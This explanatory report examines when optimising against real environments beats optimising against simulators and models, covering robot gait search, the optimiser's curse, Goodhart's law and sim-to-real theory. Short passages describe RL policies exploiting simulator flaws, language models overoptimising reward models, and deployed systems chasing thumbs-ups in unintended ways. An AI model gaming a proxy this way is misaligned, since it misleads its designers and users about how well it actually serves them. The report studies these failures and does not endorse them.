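# When optimisation against real environments beats optimisation against models of them

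## Optimising on the real thing and optimising on a model

Optimisation is the search for an option, such as a wing shape, a chemical plant setting or a way for a robot to walk, that does well on some measure. To find out how good each option is, whoever runs the search can test it in the real environment or predict its performance with a model of that environment. Real trials are slow and sometimes break the thing being tested. Predictions are faster and do no damage, but every model is wrong somewhere, and a search for high scores tends to end up at options whose predicted scores are too high.

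An engineer who wants a four-legged robot with nine motors to walk fast can test it on the floor by sending its motors a pattern of movements for twelve seconds, measuring how far it gets, varying the patterns that got furthest, and repeating. Or the engineer can enter the robot's masses, sizes and joints into a physics program, run the same search there, and test only the best result on the real robot. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot on which researchers did both. Each search on the hardware ran 180 trials, compared with 40,000 in the simulator. Whether the extra trials are worth the lost realism depends on the problem.

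### The terms

A *model* is anything that predicts how an option would turn out without anyone trying it, such as the physics program, a set of equations, or a neural network trained on past data. The *real environment* is the system in which people will use the result, such as the particular robot on the particular floor where it will walk. Here someone tries an option and measures the outcome. Lee and colleagues point out that two copies of the same robot may walk at different speeds with the same gait, so even a trial on another copy in a different laboratory is partly a trial on a model.

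A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the system observes. The walking policy in *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) takes in the robot's tilt, speed, joint angles and foot contacts, and outputs target angles for twelve joints twenty times a second.

Two families of search come up often. An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of options, makes new ones by altering or mixing the better ones, and discards the poor ones. Hornby, Takamura and colleagues (2005), in *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits With Two Quadruped Robots*, ran one on board Sony's four-legged entertainment robots, with a population of thirty sets of gait settings. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect more reward, a number the policy receives as it acts. Smith and colleagues' robot earns the full speed reward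 while its forward speed is within a target range, and less outside it.

A *reward model* is a network trained on human preferences to predict how people would rate an output. For example, after training on many choices people made between pairs of chatbot answers, it can score an answer that no one has read. It is a model in the sense above, although it predicts a judgement rather than a movement.

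### Selection and prediction

*Optimisation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes getting good at reaching an outcome by selection, which means keeping what worked, from doing so by prediction, which means working out what will work. It adds that most cases mix the two. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic by selection. The drug kills the susceptible ones, and the survivors don't need to understand how it works. A hacker who finds a way into a secure system relies on prediction. Dog breeding uses both, since a breeder guesses which parents will produce good puppies and then keeps the puppies that turn out well. Someone who mistakes a behaviour produced by selection for a reasoned one may expect it to carry over to new situations better than it does.

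Selection can take place in a model as well as in the world. The gait search in the simulator is selection, because it keeps what worked in the model. Demski's *Selection vs Control* gives an example of each: engineers train a robot's controller in a physics simulation, while natural selection keeps the organisms that survive in the world. A search inside a model is limited by the quality of the model, but the controller it produces still succeeds or fails by its actual consequences.

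Demski also connects the choice to the resources needed to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes none, the search can check every option and take the best. As the resources needed approach infinity, filtering becomes impossible, and the search must commit to one option and make it a good one by forethought. Most real problems fall between these extremes, which is a large part of why people mix the two approaches in practice. Some algorithms, for instance, model how the score varies across options and use that model to pick the next trial. When trials take enough resources, it can be worth planning them for what they will reveal.

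Readers of *Optimisation* disagreed about how to classify gradient descent, the method behind most neural-network training. It adjusts a network's weights slightly in whichever direction improves the score. One reader objected that it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it in effect selects among all the possible small steps. For this report, the classification matters less than whether the score came from the world or from a model of it.

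A third commenter described a common arrangement in which an optimiser that uses few resources but is only loosely constrained by reality works inside one that uses more and is tightly constrained by it, as when a company thinks up products and the market decides which survive. Robotics has many examples. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), training entirely in simulation has become a widely used way to produce walking controllers, and it works partly because the simulated motors were fitted to measurements of real ones. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes training a robot in a simulator first and then letting it go on learning from its own experience. According to the paper, starting from nothing on the hardware would be unsafe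 and wasteful, but simulators often handle contact and camera images too poorly for the robot to skip training in the real world.

Valsalam, Hiller and colleagues, in *Constructing Controllers for Physical Multilegged Robots using the ENSO Neuroevolution Approach*, survey several other ways to combine simulation with tests on the robot: continuing the evolution on the robot for a few generations at the end, testing at most one candidate per generation on the robot throughout, or using recordings from the robot to make the simulator more accurate. They doubt that late fine-tuning can always correct a behaviour that evolved to exploit the simulator's flaws.

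### What each way costs

Most of the resources a model needs go into building it. After that, each query takes a little computing, whereas each real trial takes as many resources as the one before, or more. *Physical AI* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory monograph on AI that acts in the physical world, reports that one simulation effort produced 780,000 robot trajectories in 11 hours, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of human demonstration. Another effort, using real robots, needed 50 people at 13 institutions for a year to collect 76,000.

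Real trials also cannot be sped up. In the Sony experiments the robot had to find a strip of coloured cloth, turn to face it, measure the distance, walk for seven seconds, stop, find the strip again and measure again. *Learning to Exploit Elastic Actuators for Quadruped Locomotion* (2022), a study of learning on a springy robot, notes that trials on the robot cannot run in parallel either. Simulated trials can, and in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated robots at once on a single graphics processor (GPU), producing a flat-ground walking policy in under four minutes. Humanoids are harder, and *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training them in that time, again on one GPU. By late 2026 Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *XMimic and XSoma*, had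 reduced the training time for humanoid walking to less than a minute on four GPUs. Their policy practises largely inside a *world model*, a learned predictor of what the robot will observe next.

Learning on the robot has also become faster. Smith and colleagues needed 20 minutes and roughly 20,000 samples of real experience. They compare this with an earlier controller for the same type of robot, which took 1.2 billion simulated samples, or about four and a half months of experience. A simulator can supply that much in a day. The comparison is loose because the earlier controller had to cope with many terrains. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that shares its main title with the Shanghai monograph, cites real-robot learning of assembly and cable routing in 25 to 50 minutes. So for some tasks, at least, lack of time is no longer a decisive objection to real trials, though their other drawbacks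 are harder to engineer away.

Tests on real robots are noisy. Hornby and colleagues found that the same gait settings could score quite differently on different attempts, so they ran each set three times and averaged the scores, which tripled the number of trials. The motors on Lee and colleagues' robot shut off often and inconsistently under strain. A simulator has only the noise its programmers put in, and they can replay a run exactly. They often add noise on purpose. Rudin and colleagues, for example, shove their simulated robots at random and vary the ground friction, because a robot trained only in steady conditions is likely to fall over in unsteady ones.

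An evolutionary algorithm proposes random variations, and Valsalam and colleagues warn that some of these send abnormal signals to a robot's motors, which can crash or damage the robot. Even trials without accidents wear the robot out. In a simulator, a fall does no damage, and an engineer can stage a rare or dangerous situation on demand and study it as often as necessary.

Real environments are also usually harder to reset than simulated ones. A line of code returns a fallen simulated robot to its starting position. In the experiments of As and colleagues, a person resets the real robot after every episode. Hornby and colleagues programmed their robot to get up by itself, and Smith and colleagues trained a policy to get theirs up. Outside robotics, a reset may be impossible. For example, nobody can return a patient to their condition before a wrong dose, or a customer to their state of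 mind before an insult.

All of this determines how many options a search can try. A model allows many more tries, but each of forty thousand simulated tries is a chance to find a mistake in the simulator as well as a chance to find a good gait. Decision theorists call the simplest form of this problem the optimiser's curse. Shanghai AI Laboratory lists simulator errors that RL can learn to exploit, such as bodies that sink into one another, jitter that gives a free push, and feet that stick where they should slide. As a safeguard that takes little compute, the monograph recommends replaying some of the winning behaviours with a smaller time step or altered contact settings and discarding those that stop working.

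### The dynamics gap and the objective gap

Roboticists use the term *reality gap* for the difference between an option's performance in a simulator and its performance in reality. The term can conflate two errors that need different fixes: the *dynamics gap*, which comes from mispredicting what will happen, and the *objective gap*, which comes from scoring something other than the intended goal.

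A little notation makes the split exact. Write m(x) for what the model predicts will happen with option x, and o(x) for what does happen. Write s for the score the optimiser works with, and v for the value that people really care about. The total error in the score is then:

s(m(x)) − v(o(x)) = [s(m(x)) − s(o(x))] + [s(o(x)) − v(o(x))]

The bracket that compares m(x) with o(x) is the dynamics gap, and the bracket that compares s with v is the objective gap. Suppose a simulator predicts that a gait will move a robot at 25 cm/s. On the floor, the tracking system measures 15 cm/s, but the robot veers to one side and approaches its target at only 12 cm/s. The simulator's score was 13 cm/s too high, of which 10 is the dynamics gap and 3 is the objective gap. Testing the gait on the floor replaces m(x) with o(x), which removes the dynamics gap but leaves the objective gap, because the optimiser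 still scores gaits with s.

Some dynamics errors come from wrong settings, such as too low a value for friction, and can be corrected with measurements. Others are structural, meaning that the model lacks a mechanism that no parameter setting can supply. The Shanghai monograph describes a hypothetical case in which robots stall while pulling open office drawers, though the simulated robot opens them easily, because the simulation omits the real drawers' soft-close damper and catch. Adjusting the simulated friction would not reproduce the stall accurately, so engineers would have to add the missing parts. The monograph also gives an example of an objective gap, in which a simulated test counts a part as correctly inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Improving the simulated physics would not help if the test stayed the same.

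The monograph's longer list separates out sensor errors and mismatches between the situations met in training and those met in use. Both concern what will happen, so they fit on the dynamics side of the split. The second can remain even after real trials, because a trial closes the dynamics gap only for the conditions in which it was run, and a gait that works on laboratory carpet may still fail on wet grass.

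Real trials leave the objective gap open because some signal still has to measure how good the outcome is. In the experiments of Hornby and colleagues, a distance sensor sometimes misread, so a mediocre gait would get a high score by luck, become a parent, and pull the whole search towards poor settings. They responded by re-testing any gait that had served as a parent four times. The robot of Smith and colleagues learns from an estimate of its own speed, which it computes from its accelerometer and leg movements, so an error in the estimate would become an error in the reward. Some real-robot systems use a learned classifier to decide whether an attempt succeeded, which makes the result of a real trial depend on a model.

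Language models are almost the opposite case. When a reward model scores a single chatbot answer, the full text is available and there is almost nothing to mispredict, so nearly all of the error is objective gap. Over a long conversation the dynamics gap returns, because training then requires predicting what the user will write next. Training on real users removes the need for that prediction, but a thumbs-up is still a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for the outcome people want. A deployed system can learn to get thumbs-ups in ways its designers did not intend.

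The evidence on when each approach wins varies in strength. Proofs are certain, but only where their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments change one factor and keep the rest fixed, so they support claims about causes, though usually for only one machine or task. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, changes the reward but keeps the same task, layout and optimiser. Comparisons between separate robot studies are weaker because the robots, tasks and effort all differ. Studies of real use cover the conditions that matter, but often lack a control group. Case reports and incident reports can establish that something happens but rarely how often, especially since people are more likely to write up striking successes or alarming failures than ordinary results.

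## What theory says about picking the best option by a model

Suppose a model's errors average out to zero for any given option. Someone who uses it to score a list of options and picks the highest scorer should still expect that option to turn out worse than its score suggests. An option can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, and usually both contribute. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in a 2006 paper.

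Their simplest case has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

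The general proof is short. Write v for an option's true value and u for its estimate. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then:

u(a) − v(a) ≥ u(a) − v(b) ≥ u(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than u(a). If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

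The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because error then decides the winner less often. The expected disappointment is 0.85 for three equal options, 0.54 for options worth −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 for options worth −2, 0 and 2. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the last two figures from 0.22 and 0.05, which a simulation mistake had made too low, and left the first unchanged.

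The highest-scoring option can still be a good choice. When the options' values are −1, 0 and 1, it is the best one 73% of the time. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the estimate is too optimistic but the decision is not necessarily wrong. But to choose between searching in a model and searching in the world, one has to judge how good the winner really is.

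### A million rough scores or a hundred exact trials

As a hypothetical example, suppose the true values of the options follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The model's score for each option is its true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation t. Let E(N) be the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

The scores have a standard deviation of √(1+t²), so the best of N scores averages √(1+t²) × E(N). An option with score u has an expected true value of u/(1+t²). Putting the two together:

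average true value of the model's pick = E(N) / √(1+t²)

A search by exact real trials has t = 0, so it gets E(N). The factor 1/√(1+t²) is also the correlation between score and true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) includes this formula. The result of a search is therefore E(N), which depends on the number of tries, multiplied by this correlation, which measures the accuracy of the scores.

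The first term grows very slowly. E(100) is about 2.51 and E(1,000,000) is about 4.86, so it less than doubles with ten thousand times as many tries. A million model queries beat a hundred exact trials as long as 4.86/√(1+t²) exceeds 2.51, which is true when t is below about 1.66.

| Model error t | Correlation of score with true value | Predicted value of the best of a million | Its true value | Exact trials that do as well |
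|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 5.4 | 4.35 | about 85,000 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 6.9 | 3.44 | about 2,000 |
| 1.66 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 15.4 | 1.54 | 10 |

At the break-even point, the model predicts 9.4 for the chosen option, whose actual value is 2.5, yet the search still does as well as a hundred perfect trials. So a large gap between prediction and result does not prove that using the model was a mistake. Beyond that point, extra computing is a poor way to match the hundred trials. With t = 3, it would take roughly 500 trillion queries.

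The threshold depends on the trial budget. For the 180 hardware trials and 40,000 simulated ones that Lee and colleagues ran for their walking robot, the break-even t would be about 1.2. This is a rough estimate because the calculation assumes random draws, whereas an evolutionary algorithm builds on its earlier results.

Drug companies face a similar trade-off. They can screen huge numbers of molecules with a quick laboratory test, or fewer with a test that better predicts what happens in patients. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models the process as a series of pass-or-fail decisions. It finds that when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in a test's correlation with the clinical outcome can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates screened. Similarly, in the illustration above, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth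 as much as going from 10,000 queries to about 300,000. Scannell and Bosley hypothesise that tests became worse at predicting clinical outcomes, and that this helps explain why research spending per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010 while screening became far faster.

### What breaks the example

A real model tends to make the same mistake on similar options, whereas the formula assumes that a million queries produce a million independent errors. If all the options share an error, it moves every score together and doesn't change the ranking. Smith and Winkler give the example of several strategies for one research project, all valued with the same guess about whether the technology will work.

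The model does much worse if similar options share both their errors and their true values. Suppose the million options are small variants of a hundred basic designs, and the variants of each design share one true value and one error. The million queries then amount to a hundred, and one exact trial of each design beats the model at any t above zero. If the variants share an error but differ in true value, the model still ranks them correctly within each design, so even with a large error the search finds the best variant of some design.

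The shape of the errors matters even more. Huge errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, but they occur now and then when errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the expected true value of the options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and are independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, this expected value grows without bound. If the errors have heavy tails, sufficiently heavier than those of the true values, it falls to the average of all options. Selecting with a high enough threshold then does no better than picking at random, because an enormous score is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from a good option with a moderate error.

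El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak effect, where pushing the score further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. The strong effect can occur when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that, with a correlation of 0.99 between score and goal, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal example, a correlation of 0.52 was enough to make one-in-a-million selection worthwhile.

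To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two openly available reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. But even with light tails, hard selection can fail if the size of the error depends on the true value. In one of their examples, the model scores most options exactly but gives those with true values between −1 and 1 a normal error with a variance of 4. The highest scores then go to these middling options, and hard selection can never push the winner's true value above 1. (The limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because the middling options with true values nearest 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why language models trained hard against a reward model get worse, as they do in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

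The formula also treats real trials as exact. If each trial has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the hundred trials in the example yield only 1.77 on average, and the model remains better until t reaches about 2.55. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that even picking the best arm of a randomised experiment gives an estimate that is too high. But an experimenter can halve the noise by averaging four repeats of a real trial, while a fixed model returns the same error every time.

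Repeating a measurement only helps if the noise is new each time. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a small set of test questions, which they reused in every round. The final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

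### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart described a broader version of the problem, observing that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to control something. People now use the term *Goodhart's law* loosely for any case in which optimising a proxy destroys its link with the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

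*Regressional* Goodhart is the same effect as the optimiser's curse, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so a rule fitted to measurements from low masts will be wrong above that layer.

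In *causal* Goodhart, the intervention changes the relationship. If a developer places windmills according to a map of wind speeds, the windmills may slow the wind. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Testing in the real environment helps with some of these failures more than others. Repeated trials reduce regressional failures. Trying an extreme option also exposes extremal failures, because it measures the outcome where the model is extrapolating. A small trial can miss causal failures, since testing one windmill reveals little about how a thousand would affect the wind. The cobra problem is an objective gap, so real trials don't fix it if they still measure success by counting dead snakes.

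### Correcting the scores

If high scores are too high by a predictable amount, they can be lowered to compensate. Smith and Winkler recommend doing this with a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are. In the illustration, this means dividing every score by 1+t². On average, the chosen option is then as good as its corrected score.

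The correction changes the value to expect from an option, but it can change which option to pick only when some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if one option scores 3 with an error of t = 0.5 and another scores 4 with t = 2, their corrected values are 2.4 and 0.8, so the first is the better choice. A search without the correction will drift towards the options that the model predicts least accurately.

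*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat for this reason. Ben-Haim notes that the difficulty is where to get the probability distributions. Hu and Tang took theirs from separate pilot runs. For changes accepted in the first round, with 16 test questions, their model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. But its predictions for individual settings were off by several points, and an acceptance rule built on the same method did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored higher.

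The correction also assumes that the errors are noise around the right answer. Structural mismatch violates that assumption, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which everything else is ideal. A treatment can take any level from 0 to 1, and its benefit rises in a straight line to a peak, then falls to zero at level 1. If the peak is at 0.99 and the model is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited, noise-free data spread evenly over all levels, its typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks level 1, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. Refitting on fresh data gives the same line, whereas a single real trial at level 1 would show that the prediction is wrong.

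Bastani and colleagues then tested a realistic case, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. They built a simulated population in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method, which uses a fitted model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, produced estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees, made in the same way, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce large estimated gains where there are none. The published gains could still be real, and one of the teams responded with new estimates, made without such a model, that support a gain. Of 55 comparable papers that Bastani and colleagues found in *Management Science*, 53 relied on the usual method.

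### The forecast trap

In all these cases the outcome falls short of the prediction, so someone who checks the results will notice. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) describes a failure that such a check would miss. In a simulated fishery, a manager uses one of two simplified models to set fishing levels for herring and striped bass while trying to protect cormorants, which eat herring. Model A forecasts the bass and cormorant populations accurately, but its optimal policy achieves only 38% of the best possible result. Model B forecasts badly, but its optimal policy comes close to the best possible result.

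A second example, with a single fish stock, shows how this can happen. The best policy is roughly to hold the stock at the size at which it grows fastest. One model gets that size right but almost everything else about the growth curve wrong. The other follows the true curve closely but puts the peak at too small a stock, so a manager who uses it overfishes. The poor catches match the model's predictions, so the manager concludes that nothing better is possible.

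Boettiger started a simulated manager with 99% confidence in the model that led to good decisions. After one round of comparing forecasts with observations, the manager switched almost entirely to the other model, and both the stock and the harvest ended up lower than they would have been without learning.

One way out of the trap is to try something that none of the models recommends, such as a lower quota, and see what happens. This is a reason to run real trials even when a model's predictions keep coming true. Boettiger chose the examples to prove that the trap exists, and the "real" fish in them were simulated too, so we can't tell from them how common the trap is.

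### Finding out how wrong the model is

Theory of this kind can show the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it occurs, but not the value of t for a particular simulator. Finding t requires comparing the simulator with reality, preferably on the sort of options the optimiser will pick, since a model can be accurate on ordinary options and useless at the extremes. Scannell and Bosley say that drug companies never directly measure most of the correlations their decisions depend on.

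Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, argue that people often skip this step. *Model-land* is their name for a state of mind in which the simulation is perfect and whatever is optimal in it is optimal in the world. They are especially worried about structural errors in chaotic systems, where a slight mistake in the equations can grow into a very large error in the forecast even if the starting data are perfect. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect, by analogy with the Butterfly Effect, in which the small mistake is in the starting data. Adding detail to such a model can make it less accurate. (For policies that act step by step, a result called the simulation lemma limits how far errors can accumulate.)

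"Escape from Model-Land" lists trying to optimise anything about the future as a sign that someone lives in model-land. That is too strong as a general rule, since the worked example shows that optimising on a fairly poor model can beat a small number of perfect trials. The paper more usefully distinguishes weather-like tasks, in which forecasters can compare predictions with outcomes again and again, from climate-like tasks, in which the outcome arrives too late to help. A twelve-second robot gait is weather-like, so an engineer can estimate t by running a few dozen gaits from the simulator on the real robot.

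For climate-like tasks, Thompson and Smith rely on expert judgement about how far to trust the model. In their example from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the panel's climate models gave a 90% probability that the global average temperature in 2100 would fall within a certain range. The panel's experts, some of whom had worked on those models, put the probability at about two in three.

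## What theory says about policies learned in a simulator

Picking a drug or a treatment level is a single decision, whereas a walking policy makes twenty decisions a second, and each one affects the situation it faces next. One small simulator error can therefore lead the policy into a situation that never came up in training, where its later choices may be poor even if the simulator has no other faults.

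### The simulation lemma

The standard mathematical setting is a *Markov decision process*. At each of H steps, the policy observes the current *state* (for a robot, its joint angles and speeds), picks an action and collects a reward between 0 and 1. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. One run through all H steps is an *episode*, which can earn at most H. The simulator has the same states, actions and rewards, but for any state and action, the probability it assigns to any set of next states can differ from the real one by up to e. Because the rewards match, all of the error is dynamics gap.

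The *simulation lemma*, which dates from around 2000, limits how much a policy can lose in the move to reality. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, give it in this form:

real value of the simulator's best policy ≥ real value of the truly best policy − 2H²e

If e = 0.01, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 10 in a task of 10 steps. In a task of 50 steps, the limit is 50 out of a possible 50, so the lemma doesn't rule out a policy that earns nothing.

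To see where the H² comes from, suppose one policy runs in the simulator and in reality side by side, with the two runs matching whenever they can. At each step, they diverge with probability at most e. Once they have diverged, all the remaining reward, up to H, may differ. Over H steps, the expected difference is therefore at most H × e × H. The 2 appears because the optimiser compares policies. The simulator may score the policy it picks too high by this amount and the truly best policy too low by as much.

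This argument overcounts, since two runs can part only once and a late parting affects little of the reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, keep track of how much the simulated and real probabilities still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−e)^t, so the largest possible error in one policy's score is:

H − (1 − (1−e)^H) / e

Choosing between policies doubles this limit, so the loss is at most 0.9 out of 10 in the shorter task and 21 out of 50 in the longer one. The limit for a single policy can't be improved. Suppose a real system stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but in the simulator it has a chance e at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The simulated score is then too low by exactly the amount in the formula.

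Even the tighter version requires a very small e for long tasks. A robot that acts twenty times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. To guarantee a loss of at most 10% over that time, e would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

Simulators of walking robots fall far short of this standard, yet real robots can walk using policies trained in them. This is partly because e ignores the size of an error. If a simulator places a foot one millimetre from where it really lands, the two outcomes count as different states, and e takes its maximum value of 1. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves a similar limit with the *Wasserstein distance*, which takes into account how far off a prediction is. The limit is useful when predictions are close to reality and nearby states have similar prospects. A millimetre rarely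 matters when a robot walks on a flat floor, but it can determine whether a robot gets a peg into a hole.

### Errors in the places a policy visits

The lemma depends on the simulator's worst error anywhere, but people who fit a simulator to data usually minimise its average error. Dann and colleagues argue that the average is the wrong target. A model could be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial transition, and an optimiser can find a policy that goes through that transition repeatedly, a problem called model exploitation.

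Their guarantees multiply the average error by a *coverage constant*, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. If a policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up 1% of the data, the constant is at least 50, so an average error of 0.01 on the data could be 0.5 for that policy. If the situation never appears in the data, there is no guarantee.

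A single bad state can make a policy fail completely. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) proves this with a five-state example in which the shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state from which the real system can't recover. The optimiser takes that route because the simulator doesn't penalise it.

As a remedy, Dann and colleagues set up a game in which one player searches for the policy whose simulated and real scores differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to shrink that difference. They prove that the first player's search can be treated as an ordinary RL problem in the real environment, with the simulator's prediction error as the reward. The highest total error any policy can collect bounds, up to a constant, the simulator's error in estimating any policy's value. Finding the dangerous flaws therefore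 still takes real trials, but the method concentrates them where an optimiser would do damage. In the paper's experiments on control tasks, it cut prediction error there by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

Some theory also covers domain randomisation, which means training across many varied simulators. *PolySim* (2025) includes a proof that a mixture of simulators has a smaller reality gap than any one of them. The proof requires the real dynamics to be closer to some mixture than to any single simulator, which may not hold if all the simulators lack the same mechanism.

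### Using the simulator to explore

When the simulator's best policy fails in reality, an engineer can keep training it there, adding some random actions so that it can find improvements. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that this can take an astronomical number of episodes, even when the simulator is wrong about only one thing.

The example works like a combination lock. At each step the policy picks action 1 or action 2, and only an unbroken run of action 1 leads to a particular state just before the end. The simulator is accurate up to that state but wrong about what happens next. In the simulator the state isn't worth reaching, so the best policy there picks action 2 from the start, whereas the best policy in reality picks action 1 every time.

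Someone who transfers the simulated policy and adds random actions has to complete the whole run of action 1 by luck. Even if every choice were a coin flip, the chance would be 1 in 512 for a task of 10 steps and about 1 in 560 trillion for a task of 50. Until it happens, nothing in the data shows that a better policy exists. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this approach can't reliably get the loss below e/32 unless the number of real episodes grows roughly as 2^H.

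But the simulator does contain the way to the crucial state. If the engineer trains policies in it to reach as many different states as possible, one of them will pick action 1 every time. Run in reality, it arrives on the first attempt, and the engineer sees what really happens there. The general method has four steps:

1. In the simulator, train a set of policies that between them reach every kind of state that matters.
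2. In reality, run these policies up to some step and then take random actions until the end, varying the step at which the random actions begin.
3. Use the data to estimate how much reward each action leads to, working backwards from the last step, and derive a policy from the estimates.
4. Run this policy and the simulator's best policy in reality, and keep whichever earns more.

The random actions in step 2 are necessary. Wagenmaker and colleagues construct a case in which the exploring policies alone never gather the right data. Random actions are also enough, because the exploring policies get close enough to the relevant states that only a short random search remains. The length of that search grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the total number of episodes stays polynomial.

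The method can reach any target loss if the simulator is accurate enough, and the accuracy required doesn't depend on the target. So a simulator that is too rough to produce a good policy can still produce good explorers.

The proof shows how the number of episodes grows but gives no practical estimate of that number. The guarantee contains a factor of H^16, which is larger than 2^H for tasks of up to about 100 steps. In the lock example, the guarantee requires e to be below 1/(8192H), or about 1 in 80,000 for a task of 10 steps. The exponential advantage is also only over random exploration. Even without a simulator, algorithms that explore systematically can avoid needing exponentially many episodes, although Wagenmaker and colleagues note that most of them need computations that are often unavailable in practice.

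A test on a real robot arm suggests that the idea works under much looser conditions than the proof requires. The arm had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies trained to do this in simulation failed on the real arm, even when the training varied the table's friction. Wagenmaker and colleagues then let the arm learn from real experience. It solved the task in none of six runs when the transferred policy gathered the data, but in all six when a set of 15 exploring policies did.

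If the two methods were equally good, a split this lopsided in favour of the exploring policies would occur about once in 900 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this was one task on one robot. The six failures also appear to have started from the same simulator-trained policy, and a second round of training in the simulator might, by chance, have produced a better one. The exploring policies also did better in two further tests that used an altered simulator in place of reality.

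### Combining simulated and real data

An engineer with a simulator and a robot could also pool the data from both. For a problem with S states, A actions and a horizon of H steps, learning from real experience alone takes on the order of H³SA/L² real samples to bring the loss down to L. In *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove that, in the worst case, adding data from a slightly wrong simulator reduces this number by at most a constant factor if nobody knows where the errors are. The simulator may differ from reality by just enough to change which action is best, and detecting so small a difference takes about as many real samples as learning without the simulator.

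The result applies only when L is small compared with the simulator's error, so it doesn't contradict the simulation lemma. With 10 steps and e = 0.01, someone who can accept a loss of 0.9 out of 10 needs no real trials, while someone who wants a loss below about 0.02 gains almost nothing from the simulator in the worst case. For losses between those figures, neither result establishes how much the simulator helps. Qu and colleagues' result is also consistent with the work on exploration, because they compare against the best possible way of exploring, not against random actions.

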